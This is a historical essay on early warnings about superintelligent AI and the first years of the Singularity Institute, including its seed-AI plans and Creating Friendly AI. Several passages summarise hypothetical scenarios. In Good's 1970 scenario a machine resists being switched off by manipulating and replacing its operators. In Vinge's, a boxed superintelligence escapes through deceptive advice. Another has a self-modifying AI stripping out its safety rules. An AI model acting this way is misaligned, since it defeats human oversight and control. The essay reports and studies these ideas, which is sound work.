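# The Singularity Institute and the start of organised research on existential risk from AI

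## Warnings about superintelligent machines before 2000

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that started work in July 2000 and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It first worked on how to build artificial intelligence more capable than any person, and later on how to keep such an intelligence from destroying the people who built it. Companies, universities and governments now pay people to work on the second problem. Before 2000 nobody worked on it as a job, although scientists and writers had raised it on and off for half a century.

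### Four terms

The usual definition of an existential risk dates from just after this period. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by whether they affect one person, a local group or the whole world, and by whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction would therefore count, but so would the survival of civilisation in a permanently stunted form. A world war with conventional weapons would not, because people could rebuild.

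The wording refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, which need not be human, so it might not cover a future in which machines replaced people and flourished. Bostrom put it more simply in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, his announcement of the paper on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He wrote there of ways in which humankind could go extinct or permanently lose its potential, which is closer to how people now use the term "existential risk".

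Bostrom also defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Burden and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he deliberately left open how anyone might build it. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that would follow if each improved machine were better at designing the next.

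The word "singularity" has had several meanings. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and made the creation of superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses the word for the intelligence explosion itself. The Singularity Institute in its early years followed Vinge. Superhuman intelligence could exist without an intelligence explosion, because machines somewhat cleverer than people might still improve one another slowly.

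### From Turing to Vinge

Alan Turing gave an early warning in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He disputed the claim that nobody can make a machine think for them, and spent much of the talk on how a machine might learn by keeping an ordered record of the situations it had met, what it had done in each, and whether the result was good or bad. At the end, he said that once machine thinking had begun, he expected it to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on each other. Turing concluded that at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, but he proposed no remedy.

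The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, proposed a mechanism in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The first sixteen pages cover neurons, random networks and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early design for a machine that learns to recognise shapes. On the seventeenth and last page of the text, Good asked what success would lead to. He argued that once somebody had a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

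Good also expected people to have little time to react. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it neared some critical size, and that the world would then pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore considered it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Equally specific advice about which research to favour for the sake of safety is hard to find for years afterwards. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which pointed to the 1970s or 1980s.

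The widely quoted passage comes from a later monograph, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most people date it to 1965, though it was formally published in 1966, and Good's own note, as given in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, dates the first draft to April 1963. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

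Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong for his premises. They imply that machines could design better machines, but not how quickly. If each round of improvement is harder than the last, one machine can design the next without causing an explosion. His 1959 lecture at least supported the claim with an assumption about critical size. The whole benefit depends on the machine being docile, but Good gives this condition half a sentence and does not say there how anyone would meet it. He did not write the monograph as a warning. He opened it by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and went on to present a theory of how assemblies of neurons might work.

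Four years later, Good was more uneasy. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, reprints parts of a 1970 paper in which he took up the obvious objection that people could always cut the power. He answered that the machine could recommend who its operators should be. It could suggest paying them well and choosing older men with no fear of losing their jobs, then replace them with robots, and have its opponents first ridiculed and later imprisoned. He concluded that people should watch the motivation of such machines as they watch that of politicians. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980 and proposed that somebody start an association for the purpose.

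Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote about the risks of delegation in a 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a science-fiction novella by Vernor Vinge. He argued that letting a servant choose how to carry out an order invites accidents, and that the more methods the servant has available, the more accidents there can be. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw" are stories about this. He did not think better communication would solve the problem, because in his view people have no well-defined wishes waiting to be expressed, even though they like to think they do. He warned that people would be tempted to build goal-seeking programs that increase their own power, partly to avoid the work of figuring out their own desires, and that with machines that powerful, slight carelessness in design could put the machine's goals ahead of people's.

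The danger Minsky described could arise from just a powerful optimiser and a muddled instruction, without an intelligence explosion or machines that resent their makers. He probably came closer than any other early writer to stating the technical difficulty.

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines were dangerous but recommended building them anyway. In *Mind Children* (1988) he wrote that they "threaten our existence", since machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But he argued that a culture that stands still will eventually face a lethal virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun. A larger and more capable culture can cope with bigger shocks, and one that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving for ever. His argument leaves out the option of making the machines safer before building them. Moravec had less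 reason than most to look for such an option, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children and believed they would continue its line if they inherited the Earth.

Vinge himself wrote the essay that popularised the word "Singularity". He listed the "physical extinction of the human race" among the possible outcomes and argued that locking a superintelligence up would not work. In a thought experiment that Muehlhauser quotes, a person is shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Vinge argued that over several such years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free once the masters followed it. Good had reached much the same view of the off switch in 1970 by imagining office politics, whereas Vinge's argument relied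 only on the difference in speed.

### A subject without a field

There is mixed evidence for the claim that the danger of superintelligent machines was already an academic topic before 2000. Most of the people who warned of it held scientific posts, and there was a little citation among them, with Vinge quoting Good. Where the warnings appeared is weaker evidence, since they came at the end of a radio talk, on the last page of a lecture about neural networks, in an afterword to a novella and in a popular book. Burden and colleagues call most thinking about the matter before 2000 "extremely speculative". The online *Timeline of AI safety* groups scientific speculation with fiction in describing the years from 1950 to 2000, and dates the appearance of organisations only from 2000.

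Two other texts come closer to scholarship. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959 on the moral consequences of automation. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell later credited him with clearly stating the risk of giving a task to an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. In 1987 Mitchell Waldrop, writing in *AI Magazine*, called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics", arguing that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it. The symposium that marked out machine ethics as a field did not take place until 2005. As far as anyone has noticed, no article cited Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

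Muehlhauser's timeline can make the early record look more connected than it was. He compiled it while running the Singularity Institute, and he selected passages from novels, lectures and essays that anticipated the institute's later concerns. One reader complained that he had left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for any criticism of the intelligence explosion from before 1993. The reader offered none and replied that people do not bother to attack an idea until it becomes popular. Both were probably right, and the exchange is evidence against calling the early work academic, because in a working field somebody would have written a rebuttal.

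Above all, the subject lacked a problem that someone could work on. The requirement to "give them the aim of serving human beings" left open what form the aim should take inside a machine, how a builder could check that it was there, and what would keep it in place once the machine began to redesign itself. There was also no salary or budget for anyone who wanted to study these questions, and no journal that would have welcomed the answers. Bostrom, writing about existential risks in general, found it "surprising how little systematic work" existed. He attributed this partly to the novelty of the technologies and the speculative, interdisciplinary character of the subject, and partly to a dislike of depressing thoughts.

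A lack of respectability also held the warnings back. The astronomer Martin Rees took human extinction seriously enough to write a book about it, *Our Final Century*, but he still placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". He compared the expectation of a singularity to belief in the Rapture.

### The Extropian list and the Foresight Institute

In the 1990s the discussion went on mainly among enthusiasts such as the Extropians, technological optimists who looked forward to much longer lives, machine intelligence and the redesign of the human body and mind, a programme known as transhumanism. Their mailing list opened in 1991. The economist Robin Hanson joined early, and Bostrom joined in 1995. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the Singularity Institute's main researcher, took part as a teenager from the mid-1990s.

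The list could produce something like organised criticism. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people, including Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's essay. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The argument then moved to the open list, and Hanson edited the results. Peers were discussing the Singularity without a journal, and they addressed it directly instead of leaving it to a closing paragraph.

It is hard to establish how much of the later thinking began on the list. Muehlhauser credits it with hundreds of discussions and many new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. He also reported that subscribers had agreed to keep everything from before 1998 private, but conceded that he had probably got the year wrong after a reader who copied the archive found posts from 1996 and 1997 in it. The first five years are still closed to outsiders, so any claim about who originated an idea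 in that period rests on memory.

The Foresight Institute, by contrast, had an office and a programme. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded it in California in 1986 to promote molecular nanotechnology, the construction of machines and materials atom by atom. Many early members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for colonies in space. In 1991 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor paid for two offshoots, including the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. From 1993 Foresight awarded a Feynman Prize for advances in the field. The technology itself did not exist, and some scientists doubted that it ever could. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in 2003 that assemblers of the kind Drexler proposed were physically impossible.

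Foresight promoted nanotechnology but also worried about it. Its members feared an accident called "gray goo", in which tiny self-copying machines escape and consume the living world. By 2000 the institute had drafted safety guidelines for developers. Bostrom lists precautions of this kind. Engineers can avoid self-replication altogether, or they can make the devices depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, keep them in sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. Given such measures, he ranks accidental misuse of nanotechnology below deliberate misuse. He also warns, citing nuclear history, that military pressure can push a technology into uses that no careful engineer would choose.

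His entry on "badly programmed superintelligence" in the same paper has no such list. It describes a machine that is given a mathematical problem and converts the solar system into a calculating device to solve it, killing the person who asked. Engineers could already write design rules for nanotechnology years before there was anything to apply them to, but for superintelligence there was only this description of an accident.

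Foresight was therefore an obvious model to follow. It had formed around a future technology that it wanted to see arrive, brought interested people together and written safety rules early. The evidence that the Singularity Institute's founders had it in mind is mostly about who met where. The Extropian and Foresight circles overlapped heavily. At the Foresight gathering of May 2000, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel talked with Yudkowsky about starting an organisation for artificial intelligence. In May 2001, Bostrom told the Extropian list that his paper on existential risks was ready to read, and described it as the one he had presented at the latest Foresight gathering. On Foresight's site, he wondered whether it might grow into a white paper for the institute.

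## The founding plan: a self-improving AI by 2010

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky, then twenty, announced a plan for creating superhuman intelligence, which is what Vinge meant by the Singularity. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the software to write, the people to win over, the money to raise and the nonprofit that would coordinate the effort, which he already called the Singularity Institute. He said he was explaining how to change the future, not predicting it.

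Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", which would start out less capable than a person but would understand its own source code and be able to rewrite both the code and its overall design. Good's ultraintelligent machine designed its successors, whereas the seed AI would improve itself. It would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again until, as Yudkowsky had put it on a mailing list a little earlier, it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology.

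### The argument for haste

Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI by 2010, and by 2005 if possible. Set out as premises and a conclusion, his reasoning runs:

1. Molecular nanotechnology will probably arrive by about 2010, and a war fought with it could kill everyone.
2. Trying to suppress a technology only does more damage.
3. A superintelligence could prevent the war.
4. Of the possible routes to superintelligence, only AI could arrive before nanotechnology.

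Therefore people should build a self-improving AI as quickly as they can.

Yudkowsky's dates were guesses at when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort and no other breakthrough intervened. He called this "Current Rate No Singularity" time. *Wired* had quoted Drexler in 1995 as expecting nanotechnology in 2015. Yudkowsky first gave it even odds of arriving by 2012, then moved the date to 2010 or earlier after reports of laboratory advances and large investments. He put AI at 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040. At the ordinary pace, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. He thought that money and programmers could close that gap, but not the thirty-year gap for uploading.

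So 2010 was a deadline, not a forecast. His forecast for AI without a special effort was 2020. That falls within the range of 2005 to 2030 that Vinge gave in 1993 and still stood by in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010).

Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how a world with nanotechnology would collapse. He did not know what the technology could do at each stage or how long its software would take to write, and he relied on a few essays and a discussion on the Extropian list. He mainly argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. That is a reason to fear the weapons, but the case for haste also depended on their being ten years away, which the argument does not show. Nobody had built Drexler's molecular assemblers by 2010, and they still do not exist.

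He expected the AI to quickly surpass human ability once it came near it, because it would then be good enough at programming to improve its own design. If the institute could afford it, a small laboratory would be ready in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The AI would use this equipment to develop full nanotechnology in perhaps a couple of days. Tiny machines would then quietly copy themselves around the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots, and from then on people would stop dying.

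This is the same technology that Yudkowsky expected to destroy the world, but controlled by a machine instead of an army. His conclusion therefore does not follow from the premise that a superintelligence *could* prevent the war. It depends mostly on the unstated premise that the superintelligence would choose to prevent the war and to leave people alive afterwards.

The argument for building AI quickly works if nanotechnology is dangerous enough, or if extra care would do little to make the AI safer. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that nanotechnology has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone if it arrives before AI, that an AI built in a hurry has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, and that an AI built later and more carefully has a 20 per cent chance. If people hurry, and the AI removes the danger from nanotechnology, they survive with probability 0.5. If they wait, they have to survive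 both dangers, and the probability is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so waiting is slightly better. But if the extra time doesn't make the AI any safer, waiting gives only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and hurrying is clearly better.

In an appendix, Yudkowsky described a way to make this comparison, which was to weigh each possible future by its probability and value and choose the action with the best total, although he said he had never used the arithmetic itself. He applied this reasoning to the race between AI and nanotechnology, but hardly at all to the differences between one AI and another. In the same appendix he wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". To those who would feel safer with an uploaded human than with an artificial mind, he replied that he doubted it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started as a baby human or a baby AI.

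The plan mentions the AI's goals mostly in passing. Yudkowsky wanted an interim goal system in place once AI programs began to swap material over the internet. He wanted a "safe" and fairly complete one, with almost all the precautions suitable for a real AI, before the programs could rewrite themselves in earnest. The final machine would have a clearly defined goal of self-enhancement. The table of contents he posted with his announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), lists 16 kilobytes on blocking patents and 28 on what to do if nanotechnology came first, but has no heading for the AI's goals.

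Yudkowsky's definition of failure has a related gap. He defined it as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system, so that no Singularity can ever happen. Read literally, this does not cover a machine that kills everyone and carries on by itself. He did add that most people would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure. But he did not plan in any detail for an AI that caused those deaths.

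The fallback plans were, if anything, less cautious. If nanotechnology arrived first, he wanted a few people to survive in space stations and a "brute-force" seed AI, designed in advance, to run on the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would allow. This AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through more possibilities. He considered it the most effective preparation, though it meant giving the most computing power to the crudest design. He also expected governments to interfere, and proposed opposing attempts to regulate AI and evading the rules if they passed. The project might take refuge in Australia or China or, as a last resort, continue through anonymous, distributed development.

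### From an open industry to a private team

Yudkowsky at first thought that a true mind was too complex for an institute to build alone, or, as he wrote, for any one project with a realistic level of funding. He planned for the institute to start an industry instead, by publishing the core of an AI, called Aicore, as open-source software, which anyone may use and improve. The designers of the Web had similarly supplied its protocols and left others to make the pages.

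Aicore would supply general abilities such as planning, prediction and the analysis of causes. Other programmers would add "domdules", short for domain modules, each of which would handle one subject. For example, a domdule for a company's cash flow would contain data structures that represent payments and balances, and small pieces of code that detect simple facts about them, such as a similarity or a change over time. Aicore would combine these facts with its goals and could then devise its own designs or plans. After a little experience with a new subject, the AI would be able to apply anything it had already learned, such as how to look for anomalies.

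Yudkowsky proposed a deliberately dull first product, an AI tool that made software cheaper to write and easier to debug. He distrusted the old promise that AI would replace human experts. By his figure, information technology took half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would attract companies. The work would also give the AI practice on programs, which he regarded as its natural subject. He compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because people have a visual cortex but nothing comparable for source code.

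A "self-optimising compiler" was to be an intermediate step between this tool and a superintelligence. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. An AI that understood programs in every language, including machine code, could also translate and improve its own program. Yudkowsky did not think this would be enough, because he expected the result to be a superbly optimised version of the same design, with some new tricks but no real creativity. Using everything the industry had produced, a further project would have to supply that creativity and build the seed AI itself, which he named Elisson.

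He estimated costs only for the beginning of the work. He would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to support two developers, including himself, for three years. He expected it to take four years to get a substantial number of users, which made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". His estimates for this easier early work were detailed, though he called the development times wild guesses. He left six years for the harder stages that had to follow by 2010, but declined to schedule them.

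The plan also required a founder with energy, charisma and a talent for organisation. Yudkowsky was extremely reluctant to be that person, but he founded the institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). The online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000, while Yudkowsky's note on the plan gives only the month.

By 1 September he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. He wrote that the institute might not need an AI industry and did not currently intend to work in the open. A private research team would build the seed AI, and he cut the long sequence of products to three stages. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had expected. If it proved harder, the institute could fall back on the old plan.

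This was a large reversal to make in eight months. In January he had argued that a closed project would spend all its resources on a few simple algorithms and the basic tools. His own design document had changed since then, but nobody had run an experiment or written a program that showed otherwise. The revision also removed a check that the first plan contained almost by accident, because customers and volunteers would have found out quickly whether Aicore did anything useful.

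In the spring of 2001 the tax authorities recognised the institute as a public charity, which made donations to it tax-deductible. According to the timeline, it began accepting them on 8 April. Yudkowsky's notice on the Foresight Institute's site, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described the current work as analysing seed AI, goals for a benevolent AI and the Singularity. The long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level.

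### Designing a mind by hand

The design document behind the plan was older than the institute. Yudkowsky posted a first version, "about halfway complete at 210K", in September 1998 under the title *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)*. He finished a rewritten version just before the Foresight gathering of May 2000 and announced it in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." By the following year he was referring programmers to "General Intelligence and Seed AI".

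*Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (Yudkowsky, 1999) argued that a young AI already has a rich environment to perceive, which is code. Researchers who wanted to ground a machine's ideas in experience usually thought of cameras, robots or simulated worlds. Yudkowsky took the details from David Marr, who had studied how vision turns a flat pattern of light into a model of solid objects. Marr proposed intermediate layers, each extracting somewhat higher-level features from the layer below. Yudkowsky wanted the same for programs, so that the AI would perceive code at levels between the raw characters and a full understanding of its purpose.

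Yudkowsky's evidence that a program could improve itself came mainly from Eurisko, written by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find promising ideas. It stored them in a form it could take apart and change, and some of them were about how to improve other heuristics. In an example from *The Plan to Singularity*, a program has the rule "Investigate extreme cases" and tries "Investigate cases close to extremes" instead. If the new rule leads to better results, the program keeps it and starts the next search from a better position. He credited Eurisko with doing at least one thing no human had done in fields from game-playing to chip design, and called it the best existing example of a seed AI.

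He was probably right that the idea deserved more attention than it got. Two years later he complained that other researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed hypothesis instead of a tool to reuse, that even Lenat's next project apparently did not use its ideas, and that nobody could experiment with the source code because it was not open. He also conceded there that the results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. Eurisko is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because it improved its rules within Lenat's design and did not become generally intelligent.

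Yudkowsky saw this difficulty. The plan included a worldwide pool in which AI programs would share heuristics, and he wondered whether all the interesting results would turn up in the first two days. Good's argument is open to the same doubt. Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI would also have general intelligence, and could understand why a change was an improvement instead of finding it by chance. No program had yet shown that this was enough. Fifteen years later, Yampolskiy was still analysing how the limits of computation restrict such a process, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015).

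The clearest account of what the programmers were supposed to do is *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message posted in August 2001 to SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list for discussing superintelligence and similar subjects. The first steps were to get the separate parts of the AI working in isolation, and then to get them working together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance, assemble the symbols for it by hand, and debug the machinery until the thought came out. They were not allowed to write special code for that one case.

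After that the work split into three tracks. On the first, the AI would acquire symbols. Programmers would hand-code a symbol for "three billiard balls", work up to "three sets of four billiard balls", and then hand-code a symbol for "number". They would then delete the symbol for "three billiard balls" and see whether the AI could form it again, first with their help and later because it was useful in a simple model world. Finally, the AI would form "number" by itself. On the second track, it would move from one fixed thought to templates with blanks to fill in, and then to thoughts as free in form as grammatical sentences. On the third, it would learn to let one thought set off another, until real sequences of thoughts occurred.

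Yudkowsky guessed that an AI could learn noughts and crosses once it had real sequences of thoughts, simple templates and a handful of hand-coded symbols. If it could also combine its thoughts freely and had a hand-coded symbol for "number", he expected "serious intelligence and occasional creativity". On his scale, this second stage is only two steps further along one track and one step further along another. He admitted leaving out memory, the senses and a good deal else, and he gave no dates. The list makes getting from a children's game to serious intelligence look like a matter of completing the remaining work, but nothing in it shows why that should be so.

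The project would have three stages. In the first, the programmers would try to reach general intelligence while Eurisko-like heuristics improved one another in the background without any understanding. In the second, the AI would use its intelligence to understand its own design and replace the code written for it with its own machine code. In the third, people would mostly teach the AI until its skills reached human level or it acquired more hardware, and the Singularity would follow. Yudkowsky used the term "hard takeoff" for the point when the AI was improving without significant human help and would not stop until it was well past human intelligence.

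By this time he no longer treated the AI's goals as a detail. He had published *Creating Friendly AI* two months before, and he now insisted that the structure for Friendliness be complete before the AI wrote its own machine code or showed significant creativity in modelling itself. He argued, reasonably, that he could not promise a hard takeoff would wait until the last part was in place, because he believed he knew how to build things that would be sufficient for one but did not know which of them were necessary. He still expected Friendliness to be a small part of the work. In February 2002, in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, he guessed that building a seed AI would be 80 per cent general intelligence, 10 per cent self-improvement and 10 per cent Friendliness.

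### The Flare programming language

The institute's only organised software project in these years was a programming language. Yudkowsky argued that existing languages made it awkward for a program to record facts about other programs, and that an AI meant to understand its own code would have to do this constantly. A human programmer may know that a number is a price, that another part of the program relies on it, and that it was wrong last week, but most of this never appears in the code.

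Flare was supposed to provide a place for such facts. Both the program and its data would be XML, a standard format that arranges information as a tree of labelled elements. Anyone could attach a new element to an existing one without disturbing what was already there. The Singularity Institute's *Idioms of Flare* contrasted this with C++ and Java, in which objects have no space for extra data, and with Lisp, the traditional language of AI research, in which programs and data are both lists and adding to a list changes its meaning. Instead of typing XML, programmers would write in a Python-like notation called FlareSpeak, and the system would maintain the underlying tree.

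In the original plan, Flare also had a political purpose. It was easier to build than an AI and much easier to explain, so it could bring the institute volunteers, contacts and a first success. Yudkowsky conceded that work on the AI could start without it, in Python. He wrote that he felt guilty about spending time on anything except AI.

Work on the Flare programming language began with very few resources. On 16 July 2001, Yudkowsky published some quickly written notes for programmers in *PROJ: Flare* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He said that there was no funding and mentioned a programmer in Atlanta who might lead the work as a part-time volunteer. Eight days later, in *Fwd: flare announcement*, he reported that the board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. The institute still made ambitious claims for the language. *Goals of Flare* (2001), one of the institute's introductions to it, opened with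 a foreword entitled "Earth needs Flare" and presented the language as the next step beyond object orientation, then the dominant style of programming.

The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. The timeline attributes the decision to technical challenges and changing priorities, but quotes nobody who took part in it, so the reason is uncertain. The circumstances suggest that the project had little support. It had started without money, under a volunteer, and the change to a private team had ended the plan for an industry that Flare was supposed to help create. In his milestones of August 2001, Yudkowsky still called the language necessary, but also wrote that the milestones were unrelated to it.

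The institute did not produce a working seed AI in this period either. The timeline for 2000 to 2003 lists design documents, guidelines, mailing lists, a better website and a few role-playing experiments, but no release of Flare and no program that had passed even the first milestones. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still telling the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. He later described everything he had written through 2002 as "completely obsolete".

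### Many parts or one method

The most developed statement of the technical approach came shortly before the effort faded. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a book on general AI, circulated as a draft in April 2002, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that intelligence has no single secret. He thought a mind consists of many specialised parts that depend on one another. Just as an animal cannot hunt at all without a heart, even though the heart does not catch prey, a mind missing one part may not work at all.

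He supported this with an argument from evolutionary biology. Suppose an eye needs five independent genes, each of which occurs in a fifth of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 would then have a complete eye, so evolution could hardly favour any of the genes for its contribution to sight. Complicated organs must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and so must the complicated machinery of the mind. He concluded that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba rather than the small differences that make one person cleverer than another.

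His model has five layers: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Code is the bottom layer in a machine, as nerve cells are in a brain. Sensory modalities are systems such as vision, which people also use to form mental images. Concepts are ideas such as "three" and "number", thoughts combine concepts into structures, and deliberation strings thoughts together to solve a problem. The last three layers match the three tracks of the 2001 milestones. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to pass through the layers in the order evolution produced them. Evolution built complicated animals first and general intelligence last, because it cannot plan ahead. A human designer could start with a primitive version of every part, get a complete but "imbecilic" mind, and use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest.

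Yudkowsky aimed most of the chapter's criticism at what he called physics envy, the hope of finding one simple principle behind intelligence. One of his examples was neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units whose connections are adjusted automatically until the output is right. Promoters had claimed that these networks had "the same parallel architecture as the human brain", and he replied that comparing them to an earthworm's brain would have been more honest. He granted that networks could learn any problem in which small changes lead towards a solution gradually enough for the available computing power. But he regarded them as useful tools for the early stages of an AI, not as a substitute for a designed mind.

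AI developed in nearly the opposite way. Very large neural networks, trained on huge quantities of text, images and code, came to dominate the field. Programmers do not give them a symbol for "three" or a template for a thought. The code that defines and trains such a network is short compared with what the network learns to do, and most of that ability lies in billions of numbers set during training.

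Yudkowsky may still have been right that minds have many parts. A trained network can develop specialised parts, and researchers have found some. His mistake was to infer that because the finished mind is complicated, people have to design the complications. Evolution, which he discusses at length, was already a counterexample, since a blind and rather simple process produced the human brain. He thought human designers should do better than evolution because they have foresight. In practice, a simple method with enough data and computing power did better than the designers.

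Some of his other expectations held up well. In 1999 he wanted ordinary products to use "scalable software", which gets qualitatively better, and not just faster, with more computing power, so that people would keep buying faster chips. Large neural networks fit this description well. He was also right that there would be a big market for AI that helps programmers write and debug code. Both results came from neural networks, though he had dismissed the idea that they could replace a designed mind.

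The change of method also changes what self-improvement means. Yudkowsky's seed AI would find its thoughts in its own program, which its programmers had documented for it. A trained network can read the code that trained it, but that code reveals little about how the network reaches its answers, and the billions of numbers in the network come without explanations. Such a system can still speed up AI research by writing better training programs or running experiments, which is closer to Good's picture of machines designing their successors than to a mind editing itself. Checking the machine's goals is difficult for the same reason. Programmers would write the goal system in Yudkowsky's design and could inspect it, whereas a trained network has no labelled part where they could look for its goals.

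## Creating Friendly AI: the first safety design, 2001

In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on the design document for his seed AI to write what he called a small subpaper about the AI's goals. *Creating Friendly AI* took him eight months and came to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the design. In April 2001 he announced a draft, an "open commentary" version for the academic and futurist communities. He promised readers that "The answer to your question IS here" and asked them to check the index of frequently asked questions before sending him more.

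The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, appeared on 15 June. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to design a goal system that would keep a machine benevolent while it rewrote itself and became far more intelligent than its makers. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction that also ran on Ray Kurzweil's website, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The capitalised "Friendly" is a technical term for how the machine acts, and the machine need not feel anything like human friendship.

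Yudkowsky divided the problem into content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how an AI learns to make them) and structure (what makes it want to learn). He thought any project capable of building a powerful AI would have to solve the general problem of learning anyway, so he spent most of his effort on structure. The Alignment Forum's wiki summary of *Creating Friendly AI* likewise describes the work as dealing with the architecture of goal systems, not with which goals to put in them.

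For the content of the AI's goals, Yudkowsky assumed "volition-based Friendliness". The AI would avoid causing pain, death or alteration that people had not agreed to, and would try to grant their requests. In the most extreme case, a superintelligence he called the Sysop would run all the matter in human space like a computer's operating system and block any attempt to harm someone without that person's permission. Yudkowsky knew that consent raises hard questions, but he regarded them as fine detail. He quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about citizens whom nobody may help without their consent, even when they go mad, and inserted "defined how?" after both "self-aware" and "without consent".

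### Why fixed rules would fail

In Isaac Asimov's stories, engineers build a few laws into every robot, and the first law forbids it to harm a human being. Yudkowsky thought this could not work in a seed AI, because a seed AI can change any part of its own code. A rule will survive repeated rewriting only if the AI has some reason to keep it. Programmers could make a young AI believe that the sky is green, whatever its camera showed, but once the AI could examine how it formed its beliefs, it would find and repair the anomaly. It would also remove a ban on killing if the ban served none of its goals.

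The programmers might then add a second rule to protect the first, and a third to protect the second. Eventually they would have to stop the AI from thinking carefully about its goals at all, and every gain in its intelligence would make it more dangerous to them. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly," Yudkowsky wrote, "you've already lost." He wanted Friendliness instead to be stable for the same reason that a fast method of sorting data would be. If somebody replaced the fast method with a slow one, the AI would put the fast one back, or reinvent it if it had forgotten how it worked.

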